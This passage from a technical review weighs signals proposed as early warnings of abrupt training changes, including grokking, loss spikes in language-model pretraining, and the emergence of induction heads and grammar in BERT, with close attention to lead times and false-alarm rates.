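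Truong and colleagues reply that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's output. Many transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside the network and so cancel much of the effect of larger weights. In a small attention model with such layers, the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent, and holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. When they removed the layers, the delay law held again, but was about twice as steep.

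*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) fits this pattern. In a normalised transformer, limiting the weight norm did not change how the attention heads specialised, but resetting the heads did. Large language models generally have normalisation layers, so the causal result may not carry over to them. The norm of the last weight matrix, which turns internal activity into a score for each possible answer, did stay consistent in the normalised model. Developers who want to use weight norms should therefore log that layer separately.

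Even where the norm is a cause, it can be a poor warning sign. In *ILDR*, the alarm went off when the norm dropped below 75% of its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, this happened about 450 steps after the network had generalised. In a single run on a harder task, combining reorderings of five objects, the alarm went off at step 7,600, which was 12,600 steps before the network generalised at step 20,200. How far the norm falls before a network generalises depends on the task, so a fixed drop of 25% can come before or after the change.

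Howe found that a norm alarm worked on ordinary training runs with handwritten digits. Howe then applied it to runs in which experimenters had held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalise. Many of these networks generalised anyway, and the alarm's median lead time fell to zero. The alarm relied on a relationship between the norm and generalisation that held only while the training method stayed the same.

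### Early oscillations in the loss

Recording the training loss takes just as little compute. In 2023, Notsawo and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, to look for signs of grokking near the start of the loss curve. Strong, slow oscillations there suggested that a network would generalise if it trained for much longer.

The method predicts whether a run will generalise but, as Howe notes, not when. It could therefore help a developer decide which runs to watch, but not when to test them. Training on the same arithmetic tasks also produces loss spikes, which are a separate forecasting problem.

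### Does the order of two updates matter?

The longest lead times come from a measurement called the commutator defect. Take two batches of training examples, A and B. Starting from the same weights, update the network on A and then on B. Then go back to the start and update on B first. If the loss landscape is an even slope, both routes end at the same point. If it is curved, they usually end at different points, much as walking east and then north on a globe can lead somewhere different from walking north and then east. The defect is

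D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

where θ_AB holds the weights after A then B, θ_BA those after B then A, g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting point, and η is the step length.

Suppose a network has one weight, at 0. The losses on batches A and B both have a slope of 1 there, but A's has a curvature of 3 and B's has a curvature of 1. Let η be 0.1. Updating on A first moves the weight to −0.1, where B's slope is 0.9, so updating on B then moves it to −0.19. Updating on B first also moves the weight to −0.1, but A's slope there is 0.7, so updating on A then moves it to −0.17. The two final weights differ by 0.02, and dividing that by 0.1 × 0.1 gives D = 2.

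If both slopes are 0.1 instead of 1 and the curvatures stay the same, D rises to 20. So D can grow tenfold just because the gradients have shrunk, which commonly happens once a network has fitted its training examples. In a real network the curvature changes too, so we cannot tell from D alone whether a rise came from smaller gradients or from a change in curvature.

Xu's alarm goes off when the median of several measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Four operations in the arithmetic experiments led to grokking, and each was run three times. In all 12 runs, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

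In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) then tried the same alarm on two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reads a string of brackets and reports how many are open at each position. Xu varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 or more. On SCAN, the alarm preceded 11 of the 12 cases of grokking, by 800 to 112,000 steps. On Dyck, it preceded all 15 cases in the table of runs, by 200 to 65,000 steps, although the number is given as 14 at one point in the text.

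These lead times depend heavily on how grokking is defined. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu counts a network as having grokked once its test accuracy has stayed at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%. With that definition, the average lead drops from about 4,700 steps to 800 in three Dyck runs, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 in three SCAN runs. Ordinary tests would show improvement even before 95%, so the alarm gives less warning of a change that nobody has yet seen than the larger figures suggest.

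The alarm went off at step 200 in all three of those Dyck runs, before the networks reached lasting 98% accuracy at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Because its timing was the same in each run, it did not indicate which network would generalise soonest.

Xu also reports that lead time grows slightly faster than in proportion to the time a network takes to grok, following a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN. An exponent above 1 would mean that slower runs get relatively earlier warnings. But lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so it can grow with grokking time even if the alarm is uninformative. The fastest and slowest SCAN runs with a recorded alarm grokked at steps 1,700 and 115,000. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would give them lead times of 700 and 114,000 steps, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.21. The power law is therefore weak evidence that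 the defect tracks the approach of grokking.

A bigger problem is that two of Xu's arithmetic operations never led to grokking, yet the defect still grew to 30–50 times its starting value, past the tenfold threshold. In the runs that did generalise, it eventually reached at least 513 times its starting value, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards. But Xu acknowledges that their early trajectories overlap, and that the defect also grows when the four other operations train without weight decay and do not generalise. A higher threshold would separate the groups better, but the warning would come later, and Xu gives no lead times for one.

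The paper on SCAN and Dyck reports "0 false positives" in six control runs, but this means only that none of the controls generalised, and the alarm may still have gone off. The two studies therefore support a low miss rate but give no false-alarm rate, which the arithmetic results suggest could be high.

The measurement also takes considerable computation. Each one requires four forward and backward passes, and each reading in the SCAN and Dyck experiments was the median of five measurements, so a reading took 20 passes, compared with one for an ordinary training step. If the batches are the same size, a reading every 100 steps adds 20% to the computation, and one every 500 steps adds 4%. The arithmetic experiments used nine measurements per reading, or 36 passes. Smaller batches would reduce the computation but make the readings noisier. Xu describes the defect as computationally demanding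 and difficult to scale.

Xu's interventions suggest that the defect accompanies grokking without simply causing it. Pushing the weights in the direction that the defect measures did not speed up grokking in any of 27 arithmetic runs. On Dyck, a single such push cut the time to grok from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. The defect's role apparently differs between tasks, so a threshold from one task may not suit another.

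### Patterns in the weight matrices

Xu's arithmetic study includes another signal, which has a better record on control runs. It measures how many independent directions the last ten weight updates follow. In all 12 runs with grokking, the gap in strength between the second and third strongest directions shrank by a factor of about 40 on average before the network generalised. It shrank in only one of 12 control runs, and that network unexpectedly generalised at step 41,700.

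This separation is promising, but the controls had no weight decay, and weight decay changes the updates whether or not a network is about to generalise. Xu also measures the drop by comparing an early peak with the value at the grokking step, which nobody knows during the run. The next test would be to fix a threshold beforehand and apply it to runs with weight decay that fail to generalise.

Networks can also lose the ability to generalise if training continues for long enough. This late collapse, or "anti-grokking", resembles an alignment failure more closely than grokking does, because the network loses a behaviour its developers want. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of measurements used in grokking research, cites a study whose stated aim was to detect the collapse, not to forecast it. The study used WeightWatcher, a tool that analyses the eigenvalues of weight matrices and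 does not need test data.

### Distances between representations

If a network has found a general method, questions with the same answer should produce similar internal activity, and questions with different answers should produce different activity. The main signal in *ILDR* measures this in the second-to-last layer, using questions that the network has not trained on. The program groups the questions by correct answer, finds the centre of each group, and calculates

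distance ratio = mean squared distance between group centres / mean squared distance from each example to its own centre

Suppose the centres of two groups are 4 units apart, and the mean squared distance of examples from their own centre is 4. The ratio of the squared distance between centres to this mean is 16/4 = 4. If the centres move to 5 units apart and the mean squared distance within groups drops to 2.5, the ratio becomes 25/2.5 = 10. This is 2.5 times the baseline, which is the ratio at step 3,000, and exactly meets the alarm threshold.

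In the eight multiplication runs in which the weight norm lagged, the distance ratio gave 950 ± 250 steps' notice, with a range of 500 to 1,300. The third signal in the comparison, a moving average of the gradient, gave about 2,000 steps' notice in three of these runs but came as much as 6,500 steps late in the other five, even though the runs differed only in their random seed.

The distance ratio gives less warning when a network has more training data. In single runs, the warning came 3,400 steps before generalisation when the network trained on 20% of the questions, and 500 steps before at 30%. At 40% it came 500 steps after generalisation, and at 50% the two coincided. The signal works when a network's internal organisation improves well before its answers do, and that gap can disappear when data is plentiful.

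*ILDR* also tested cutting the learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off. This prevented two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps, and the third generalised at step 14,000. Untouched networks took about 5,600 steps on average. Such a delay would be valuable if the change were harmful. But the experiment did not make the same cut at other times, so it does not show that cutting at the alarm works better than cutting at another point.

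The distance ratio also needs unseen questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can record the network's loss on them. *ILDR* compares its signal with the weight norm and the gradient average but not with this test loss, which might give similar warning for less work. Calculating the ratio once took 136 milliseconds, against 3.3 for a training step, so calculating it every 100 steps adds 41% to the run time. The ratio also depends on grouping the network's activity by correct answer, and a language model's open-ended behaviour has no obvious set of correct answers.

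These experiments give no false-alarm rate because every network trained without intervention generalised. The warning signal could have been detecting a stage of training that networks pass through whether or not they later generalise.

### Runs that never generalise

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) compares networks that generalised with networks that did not. Its measure, D (unrelated to the commutator defect), averages 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after, and stays above 1 in the networks that never generalise. The two groups separate 100–200 epochs before grokking. These averages come from aligning the runs by when each one generalised, which a developer would learn only afterwards. Without this alignment, the average over the networks that grokked does not clearly cross 1, because they grokked at very different times.

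Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted the false alarms. Their program takes 100 training questions and records the logarithm of the probability the network gives each correct answer. It summarises these 100 values by 19 quantiles, such as the median. It then fits a linear rule, over a window of several hundred steps, for how the quantiles change from one step to the next. The signal is the rule's error, which should be small while the outputs are changing steadily. A large error suggests that the outputs are reorganising.

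The standard alarm goes off when the error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues tested it on 17 new runs, five of which showed grokking. They excluded a further group of runs that generalised too early to count as grokking.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
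| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The standard rule had a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per run. Before any alarm, a run had a 29% chance of grokking. Four of the ten counted alarms were correct, so an alarm raised that chance to only 40%. Because there were so few runs, the lead time is also uncertain (95% confidence interval: 142 to 2,426 steps). On an earlier set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught no cases of grokking.

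The study also reports a ranking score of 0.93 for the same 17 runs, meaning that a randomly chosen grokking run has about a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run without grokking. A ranking can use data from the whole run, while an alarm can use only the data so far, so a signal can do much better at ranking than as an alarm. The weight norm is an even clearer example. It scored 0.98 in a related comparison of 22 runs, but when Wang and colleagues turned it into an alarm, it never went off in the test runs. They present their own signal as a way to locate transitions and say that it is not a general early-warning method.

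A run labelled "never generalised" may simply have been stopped too early. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, at a learning rate of 0.001, none of the 16 networks with their norm held at 1.30 times the natural value generalised before step 20,000, but at least 12 had done so by step 30,000. A researcher who stopped at step 20,000 would have counted any alarm in those runs as false. Howe therefore separates runs that ended too early from runs that had learned the wrong structure and were stuck.

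Howe's collection of 466 grokking runs is the largest test of this kind, and it covers both arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe sought an alarm that goes off in at most 5% of the runs that never generalise. On digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave no false alarms in such runs when tested on unseen random seeds. Its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation.

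It then failed on runs in which experimenters had interfered with training. The interference had changed the measurements that had kept false alarms down, including the weight norm. A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' notice, but it gave more false alarms on stuck runs that resembled successful ones. Howe combined the two measurements by accepting the probe's alarm only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to allow grokking. This combination gave 12,400 steps' notice under the same interference, with no misses. It depended on knowing how grokking works, which took researchers several years to learn.

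No forecaster met the 5% limit on arithmetic. Some stuck runs had developed much of the structure that normally precedes grokking, and looked more promising than successful runs did shortly before generalising. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic also failed on digits, and vice versa.

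## Forecasting loss spikes: tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss, are a fairer test of an alarm than grokking. A program can label every spike with a fixed formula, so nobody has to decide afterwards what counts as the change. Spikes also recur, with long uneventful stretches in between, so researchers can count both missed spikes and false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models, counts 376 spikes in the pretraining of the largest one, including those on training branches the team later discarded.

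In November 2026, Karlov and Kravatskiy compared 21 statistics as predictors of loss spikes in a small transformer. They set the thresholds on one group of runs and tested them on another. Several simple statistics caught all 23 spikes in the test runs, with roughly one false alarm for each spike. Nobody has published a comparable test on a large model.

### Why the loss jumps

A spike can occur when the update steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. If the learning rate times the curvature is 2.5, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The weights overshoot further each time, and the loss grows by a factor of 2.25 per step, or about 58 over five steps. If the weights then reach a flatter region, the loss falls again. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this mechanism as one of several proposed causes and leaves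 open which of them explains the spikes in large pretraining runs.

Karlov and Kravatskiy forecast "slingshot" spikes, whose cause is better understood. These spikes, which Thilak and colleagues described in 2022, recur after a network has fitted its training examples. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces them to rounding. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Once the correct answer's logit is about 16 above the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly zero. The wrong answers still produce tiny gradients, which nothing now balances. This imbalance reinforces itself, and the average activity entering the last layer grows exponentially.

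Eventually the network becomes less certain about some examples, and their gradients suddenly return. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which by then is almost zero, so the next step is huge. Liu and colleagues typically saw updates about 50 times larger than in the previous pass through the data, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing. When they used 64-bit numbers only for the loss calculation, the spikes disappeared.

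Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, reached the same diagnosis and removed the spikes by rewriting the loss calculation, without changing the number format. Developers can therefore prevent this kind of spike instead of forecasting it. It may also be rare in language models, which matter most here. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that researchers have seen slingshot spikes mainly in grokking experiments and not in language modelling.

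### How the test worked

The transformer had two layers and learned addition modulo 97, the task from the grokking experiments. Each run lasted 8,000 steps, without weight decay. Karlov and Kravatskiy used four configurations:

- a base version that trained on 30% of the questions with a learning rate of 0.001
- a version with twice the learning rate
- a version in which Adam's average of squared gradients adapted faster
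- a version that trained on 50% of the questions.

They used four runs of each configuration to choose the alarm rules and four more to test them, which makes 16 runs for each purpose.

A program labelled spikes by comparing the average logarithm of the loss over the next 10 steps with the median over the previous 200. It marked the start of a spike when the loss had risen at least tenfold and by more than six times its usual scatter. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.002 would count if the loss had been steady. Unlike the labels, the alarms could use only past readings.

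The researchers counted an alarm as false if no spike followed within 500 steps, but they did not score steps in the recovery period after a spike. For each statistic, they looked for the rule that caught the most spikes in the first group of runs while raising no more than two false alarms per 10,000 scored steps. They then applied that rule unchanged to the second group.

### A dimension estimate and a simple ratio

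The study's main statistic estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe the recent behaviour of a measurement. The program takes the last 500 readings of the log loss and cuts them into overlapping stretches of 20, which gives 481 stretches. It treats each stretch as a point in a 20-dimensional space and finds its 20 nearest neighbours, leaving out stretches that share readings with it. If doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours, the points lie along a curve and the dimension is 1. If it quadruples the number, they lie on a surface and the dimension is 2. The estimate combines the distances from all the points:

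dimension = [n(k − 1) − 1] / Σ log(r_k / r_j)

Here n is the number of points, k is 20, and r_j is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour. The sum runs over all the points and over j from 1 to 19.

The estimate works well on signals with a known answer. It gave 1.11 for four tones that were multiples of a single frequency, and so repeated together, and 3.92 for four unrelated tones. It is harder to interpret for a training run, because it relies on repeated visits to the same region and a run may never return to one. The alarm went off when the estimate fell to about 6.31 or below, a threshold that came from the first group of runs and not from theory.

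The simpler alternative, roughness, needs only two standard deviations:

roughness = standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss / standard deviation of log loss

The roughness is about 2 for the readings 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and zero for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, because every change in the second series is the same. The alarm went off when roughness was low, meaning the loss was moving smoothly.

Roughness is closely related to the autocorrelation used in the theory of critical slowing down. For readings that fluctuate around a steady level with autocorrelation a, roughness equals √(2(1 − a)), so it falls from 1.41 when a is 0 to 0.14 when a is 0.99. A low-roughness alarm is therefore similar to a high-autocorrelation alarm, although a steady trend in the loss can also set it off.

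### Simple statistics did at least as well

The table shows eight of the 21 statistics.

| Statistic | Measurement | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum since the last check | Loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Autocorrelation, trend removed | Weight norm | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Dimension estimate | Loss | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
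| Minimum since the last check | Gradient norm | 22 of 23 | 2.34 |
| Minimum attention entropy | Attention | 15 of 23 | 1.59 |
| Minimum since the last check | Weight norm | 14 of 23 | 3.40 |
| Maximum attention logit | Attention | 4 of 23 | 1.70 |

The results for the dimension estimate and roughness differed by only one spike, which is too small a difference to rank them. But the more elaborate method had no visible advantage, even over the lowest recent value of the loss. How a measurement was summarised mattered more than which measurement was used. The weight norm's minimum missed nine spikes, while its autocorrelation missed none.

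Catching all 23 spikes is strong evidence that the miss rate is low, but not that it is zero. If the spikes were independent, a true miss rate of up to about 12% would be consistent with this result. The uncertainty is larger than that because several spikes could come from the same run.

Every statistic that caught at least 22 of the 23 spikes exceeded the limit of two false alarms per 10,000 steps on new runs, even though the configurations were the same. The rates in the full results differ by multiples of about 0.106, the amount one false alarm would add if about 94,000 steps were scored. The rate of 2.44 for roughness would then mean about 23 false alarms, so roughly half of its alarms were wrong. Roughness still did far better than chance, since random alarms at the same rate would have caught only two or three spikes. The maximum attention logit caught four, compared with about two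 expected by chance.

The rounding mechanism suggests why such simple rules work. A slingshot spike can occur only once the network is almost certain of its training answers, so a very low loss is a precondition. An alarm for low loss would catch nearly every spike, but it would also go off at times when no spike follows. This precondition has no obvious counterpart in language model pretraining, where the loss stays well above zero because no model can predict every next word.

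### The same statistics on other changes

In their detection tests, Karlov and Kravatskiy froze layers, pruned weights or cut the learning rate, and allowed 5,000 steps for an alarm. They calculated the dimension estimate from the weight norm. The table compares this estimate with the best simple statistic they highlight in each test.

| Test | Dimension estimate | Simpler statistic |
|---|---|---|
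| Small image classifier, change at step 4,000 | 27 of 28 detected; false alarms in 0 of 16 comparison records | Average size of step-to-step changes: 27 of 28; 0 of 16 |
| Same classifier, change at varying steps | 19 of 30; 5 of 10 | Average size of step-to-step changes: 30 of 30; 0 of 10 |
| Handwritten-digit classifiers, 10 settings | 26 of 87; 10 of 58 | Scatter around a straight line: 85 of 87; 9 of 58 |

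The first two rows show how much better a detector can look when changes come on a fixed schedule. The dimension estimate looked nearly perfect when every change came at step 4,000. When the timing varied, it missed 11 of 30 changes and raised alarms in half of the undisturbed runs. In the digit experiment, the researchers fitted each detector on one network and applied it unchanged to the others. The dimension estimate missed 70% of the changes in that test.

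On the small image classifier, the simple statistic that did so well on digits detected all 28 changes but raised false alarms in 10 of 16 comparison records. These results do not support using one statistic for every network, but they do show that a complicated signal should be compared with several simple ones, on networks other than the one used to tune it.

The dimension estimate succeeded most clearly at detecting frozen layers. With the threshold from the small classifier, it detected all six cases in which the researchers froze everything but the last layer of ResNet-18, a larger image network, and it raised no false alarms. It missed pruning and learning-rate cuts in that network. Freezing leaves only a small part of the network trainable, which is a far larger mechanical change than a shift in a model's preferences would be.

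The grokking results were inconclusive. In only two of six comparable runs, the estimate was higher while test accuracy rose from 10% to 90% than just before and after. When the researchers used 20% and 80% as the limits, this happened in one of six. In a post hoc search, they found a brief dip near generalisation that was deeper in every grokking run than in any control. This held for 24 of 26 settings of the estimator. It held for none when they first subtracted a straight-line trend from the weight norm, so the dip probably reflected the norm's steady drift.

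The dimension estimate worked better for choosing between finished networks. Among 29 versions of a digit encoder (a network that turns images into features for a classifier), the one with the highest estimate for its gradient norm was on average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than the best, compared with 5.47 points for a random choice. This is useful for a developer comparing many runs, but it doesn't give advance warning of a change.

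### Spikes in large pretraining runs

*K2-Horizon* also labels spikes with a formula, but the formula picks out much smaller events. It counts a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. One such spike went from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07, a rise of about 15 times the usual fluctuation. Karlov and Kravatskiy's rule would not count it because the loss did not rise tenfold. Miss rates from the two settings would therefore describe different events.

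Spike frequency also varied greatly between models. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches of text in the same order over 1.1 million steps. Including discarded branches, the smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger had 105. The data alone cannot explain that difference, and a false-alarm limit tuned on one model might not suit another.

Spikes are hard to forecast partly because a spike seems to need both a trigger and a vulnerable model. In Google's earlier PaLM model, replaying the batches from around a spike did not reproduce it when training started from a different checkpoint. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of that point. When they went back to step 196,000 instead,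 the model passed the same point without a spike. A signal that detects vulnerability would sometimes raise false alarms, because the next batches might contain no trigger.

Chance also affects lasting failures. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) labels a run as diverged when its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Of four runs that differed only in their random seed, two diverged, and nobody could have predicted which two from the settings known before training.

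### Gradient norms and attention logits

The gradient norm is the obvious candidate for a warning because many training programs already record it. The K2 Team tested whether it predicted spikes in their 375-billion-parameter model. Only the last ten steps before a spike gave a clear signal, and readings from 11 to 100 steps before added nothing measurable. When the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of pretraining and 1.8 times as high in the second. The team suspects that this late rise is part of the spike itself.

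Even within those ten steps, the signal is weak in absolute terms. The first phase had 267 spikes over 210,000 steps, not counting repeated steps, so the chance that a spike began at any given step was at most about 0.13%. A two-standard-deviation rise in the signal would increase that chance to about 0.5%. In the small transformer, the minimum gradient norm caught 22 of 23 spikes up to 500 steps ahead, which suggests that spikes develop differently there.

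Attention logits, the scores that an attention head converts into its attention weights, have a closer link to one proposed cause. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while scores of 20 and 0 put practically all the weight on one token. Experiments on smaller models have connected growing attention logits to unstable training, so developers watch the largest logit.

Attention logits are awkward to record in large runs because FlashAttention, the standard way of computing attention quickly, never stores the full table of them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that a developer would have to modify this program or repeat part of its calculation. They also say that the company behind the model Kimi K2 limited the logits directly and reported no loss spikes while training on 15.5 trillion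 tokens. This result supports controlling attention logits, but it doesn't test whether they give warning of spikes, because there were none to forecast.

A total weight norm can hide the relevant changes. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) found that the overall size of the weights fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo 7B, while a few weights grew much larger than the rest. Merrill suggests that these outliers contributed to the model's instability. The analysis was retrospective and did not include an alarm.

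### Signals designed for a particular failure

Measurements of how a layer acts on its inputs give longer lead times. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines spectral alignment as the cosine of the angle between an input to a layer and the input direction that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most. It is positive when the input points partly along that direction and negative when it points partly against it.

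In a healthy layer, a batch contains inputs of both signs, and the average is near zero. If nearly all the inputs have the same sign, the layer is responding to different examples in much the same way. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes the layer's weights grow, which enlarges the activity and gradients until the loss explodes. They can find the direction by multiplying by the weight matrix a few times, so the measurement adds little computation.

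They tested it on two failures they produced deliberately. In a small GPT-2 model trained with low-precision arithmetic, the average alignment fell below −0.2 by step 6,671, and the loss exploded around step 11,000. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a very high learning rate, the average alignment reached about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded around step 647. In the stable runs, it stayed near zero. Gradients gave little warning, because they shrank in the GPT-2 run while the alignment was collapsing, and in the Qwen model they were small in both the stable and the failing run.

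Warnings about 4,300 and 570 steps ahead would leave time to intervene. But each test had only one failing run and one stable run, and Qiu and colleagues set no threshold beforehand. They also chose which layer to examine after another measurement had shown where the problem was. A developer would have to watch many layers at once, which would make false alarms more likely. The stable Qwen run used a fifth of the failing run's learning rate, so the alignment might partly reflect that setting.

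Huang and colleagues looked instead at recent changes to the weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. In some runs they reduced the precision of the attention calculation. They measured the stable rank of the weight changes over 500 steps. Stable rank is the total squared strength across all directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. It is 2 when the change consists of two equally strong directions, and it falls towards 1 as one of them comes to dominate.

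By step 15,000, the stable rank in the run with the most severe fault had dropped to 51% of its value in a healthy run. The loss was still falling and test scores were still improving at that point, and the loss did not start rising until about step 19,000. This is good evidence that a fault can be visible inside a model while the usual measures look healthy. But the comparison requires a matching healthy run. Even the mildest fault produced a 9.9% deviation in a related measure by step 35,000, and Huang and colleagues mark no upturn in the loss for that run. They give no threshold for separating a failing run from one that can continue.

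They tracked how evenly the router spread its probabilities over the subnetworks. In several runs the probabilities became less even early in training and later evened out again, so an alarm at the first decline would have been false.

### Spikes and changes in behaviour

A loss spike is a fault in training that can damage a model, but many spikes have no visible lasting effect. In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, half of the spikes that remained in the model's history lasted four steps or fewer. In the spike that reached 1.07, the loss rose for a single step and training continued unaffected. Another 184 spikes from that phase happened on discarded branches, so they were not part of the final model's training.

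Slingshot spikes can make a network better or worse at its task. In one of Liu and colleagues' division experiments, test accuracy rose a step with each spike. In Barron and colleagues' work on another arithmetic task, one spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the same network with the corrected loss calculation reached 85%. A developer who had forecast the spike would not have known from the forecast which outcome to expect.

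Behaviour can also change without a spike. When the K2 Team tested their 3.7-billion-parameter model 20,000 steps into a later stage of training, its scores had dropped by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 points on school mathematics. The training loss showed no corresponding spike, and both scores had recovered by the next test.

An alignment-relevant shift in behaviour could be even harder to see in the loss. If the shift raises the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by 0.0001. In the K2-Horizon example, a jump of 0.18 was 15 times the usual fluctuation, so the usual fluctuation was about 0.012, or 120 times that increase.

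## Language models observed during pretraining

Some changes during pretraining are large enough to show in a language model's average loss, though an alignment-relevant shift might barely move it. Researchers have found other changes in the weights and internal activity by examining saved checkpoints. They dated all of these changes in hindsight, so none of the results is a forecast, but the results can still show whether any signal moved before the behaviour did.

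### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines 34 transformers of different sizes over the course of training. In all but the single-layer models, the loss briefly fell more steeply early in training, leaving a visible bump in the curve. The bump came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, about 1–2% of the way through training for the large models.

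In the same stretch, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from below 0.15 before the bump to about 0.4 after it, then stayed roughly constant. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

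The likely mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that works with another head in a different layer. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. The other head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position with that record and raises the probability of the token it finds there, "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences. But it made the models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

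Several experiments support this explanation. A single-layer model cannot pass information from one head to a later one, which would explain why it showed no bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could also use the previous token, single-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the changes happen at the same time.

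That coincidence gives no advance warning. Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the in-context learning score, and the loss and the induction heads changed within it. They had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, too few to establish which change came first. Howe later found an earlier step in small transformers, the formation of the previous-token head, but only by looking for that particular component.

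*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a simpler task. A small transformer had to choose one of five labels, two of which appeared in its context. It first learned to pick at random between those two, which gives a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), compared with 1.61 for guessing among all five. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The plateau at 0.69 showed that the model had learned part of the task, but did not indicate when it would learn the rest.

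### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that came before the ability it supported. They trained BERT-Base three times with different random seeds. BERT-Base has about 110 million weights and is a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

During training, some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues measured this by how often the best head for each relation attended most to the correct word. They also tested the model's grammar on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, checking whether it gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" should score higher than the same sentence ending in "himself".

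In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop, and the grammar score turned upwards later in it, no more than about 10,000 steps after the jump.

A developer would have had less notice than that. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

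where f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 30 at step 15,000, 32 at step 20,000 and 60 at step 25,000, the value for step 20,000 is 28 − 2 = 26. With Δ at 5,000 steps, as here, the calculation needs a reading from 5,000 steps after the change, which would use up at least half the lead time. A fixed threshold on the attention score might be quicker, but the study did not test one.

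The measurements that need the least compute gave mixed results. The weight norm started to rise faster only when the grammar score did, so it gave no warning. The squared gradient norm, which many training programs already log, rose sharply between the attention change and the grammar change, then slowly declined. In hindsight, it moved before the ability appeared, but without a threshold or any runs in which grammar failed to develop naturally, we cannot tell how reliable that signal would be.

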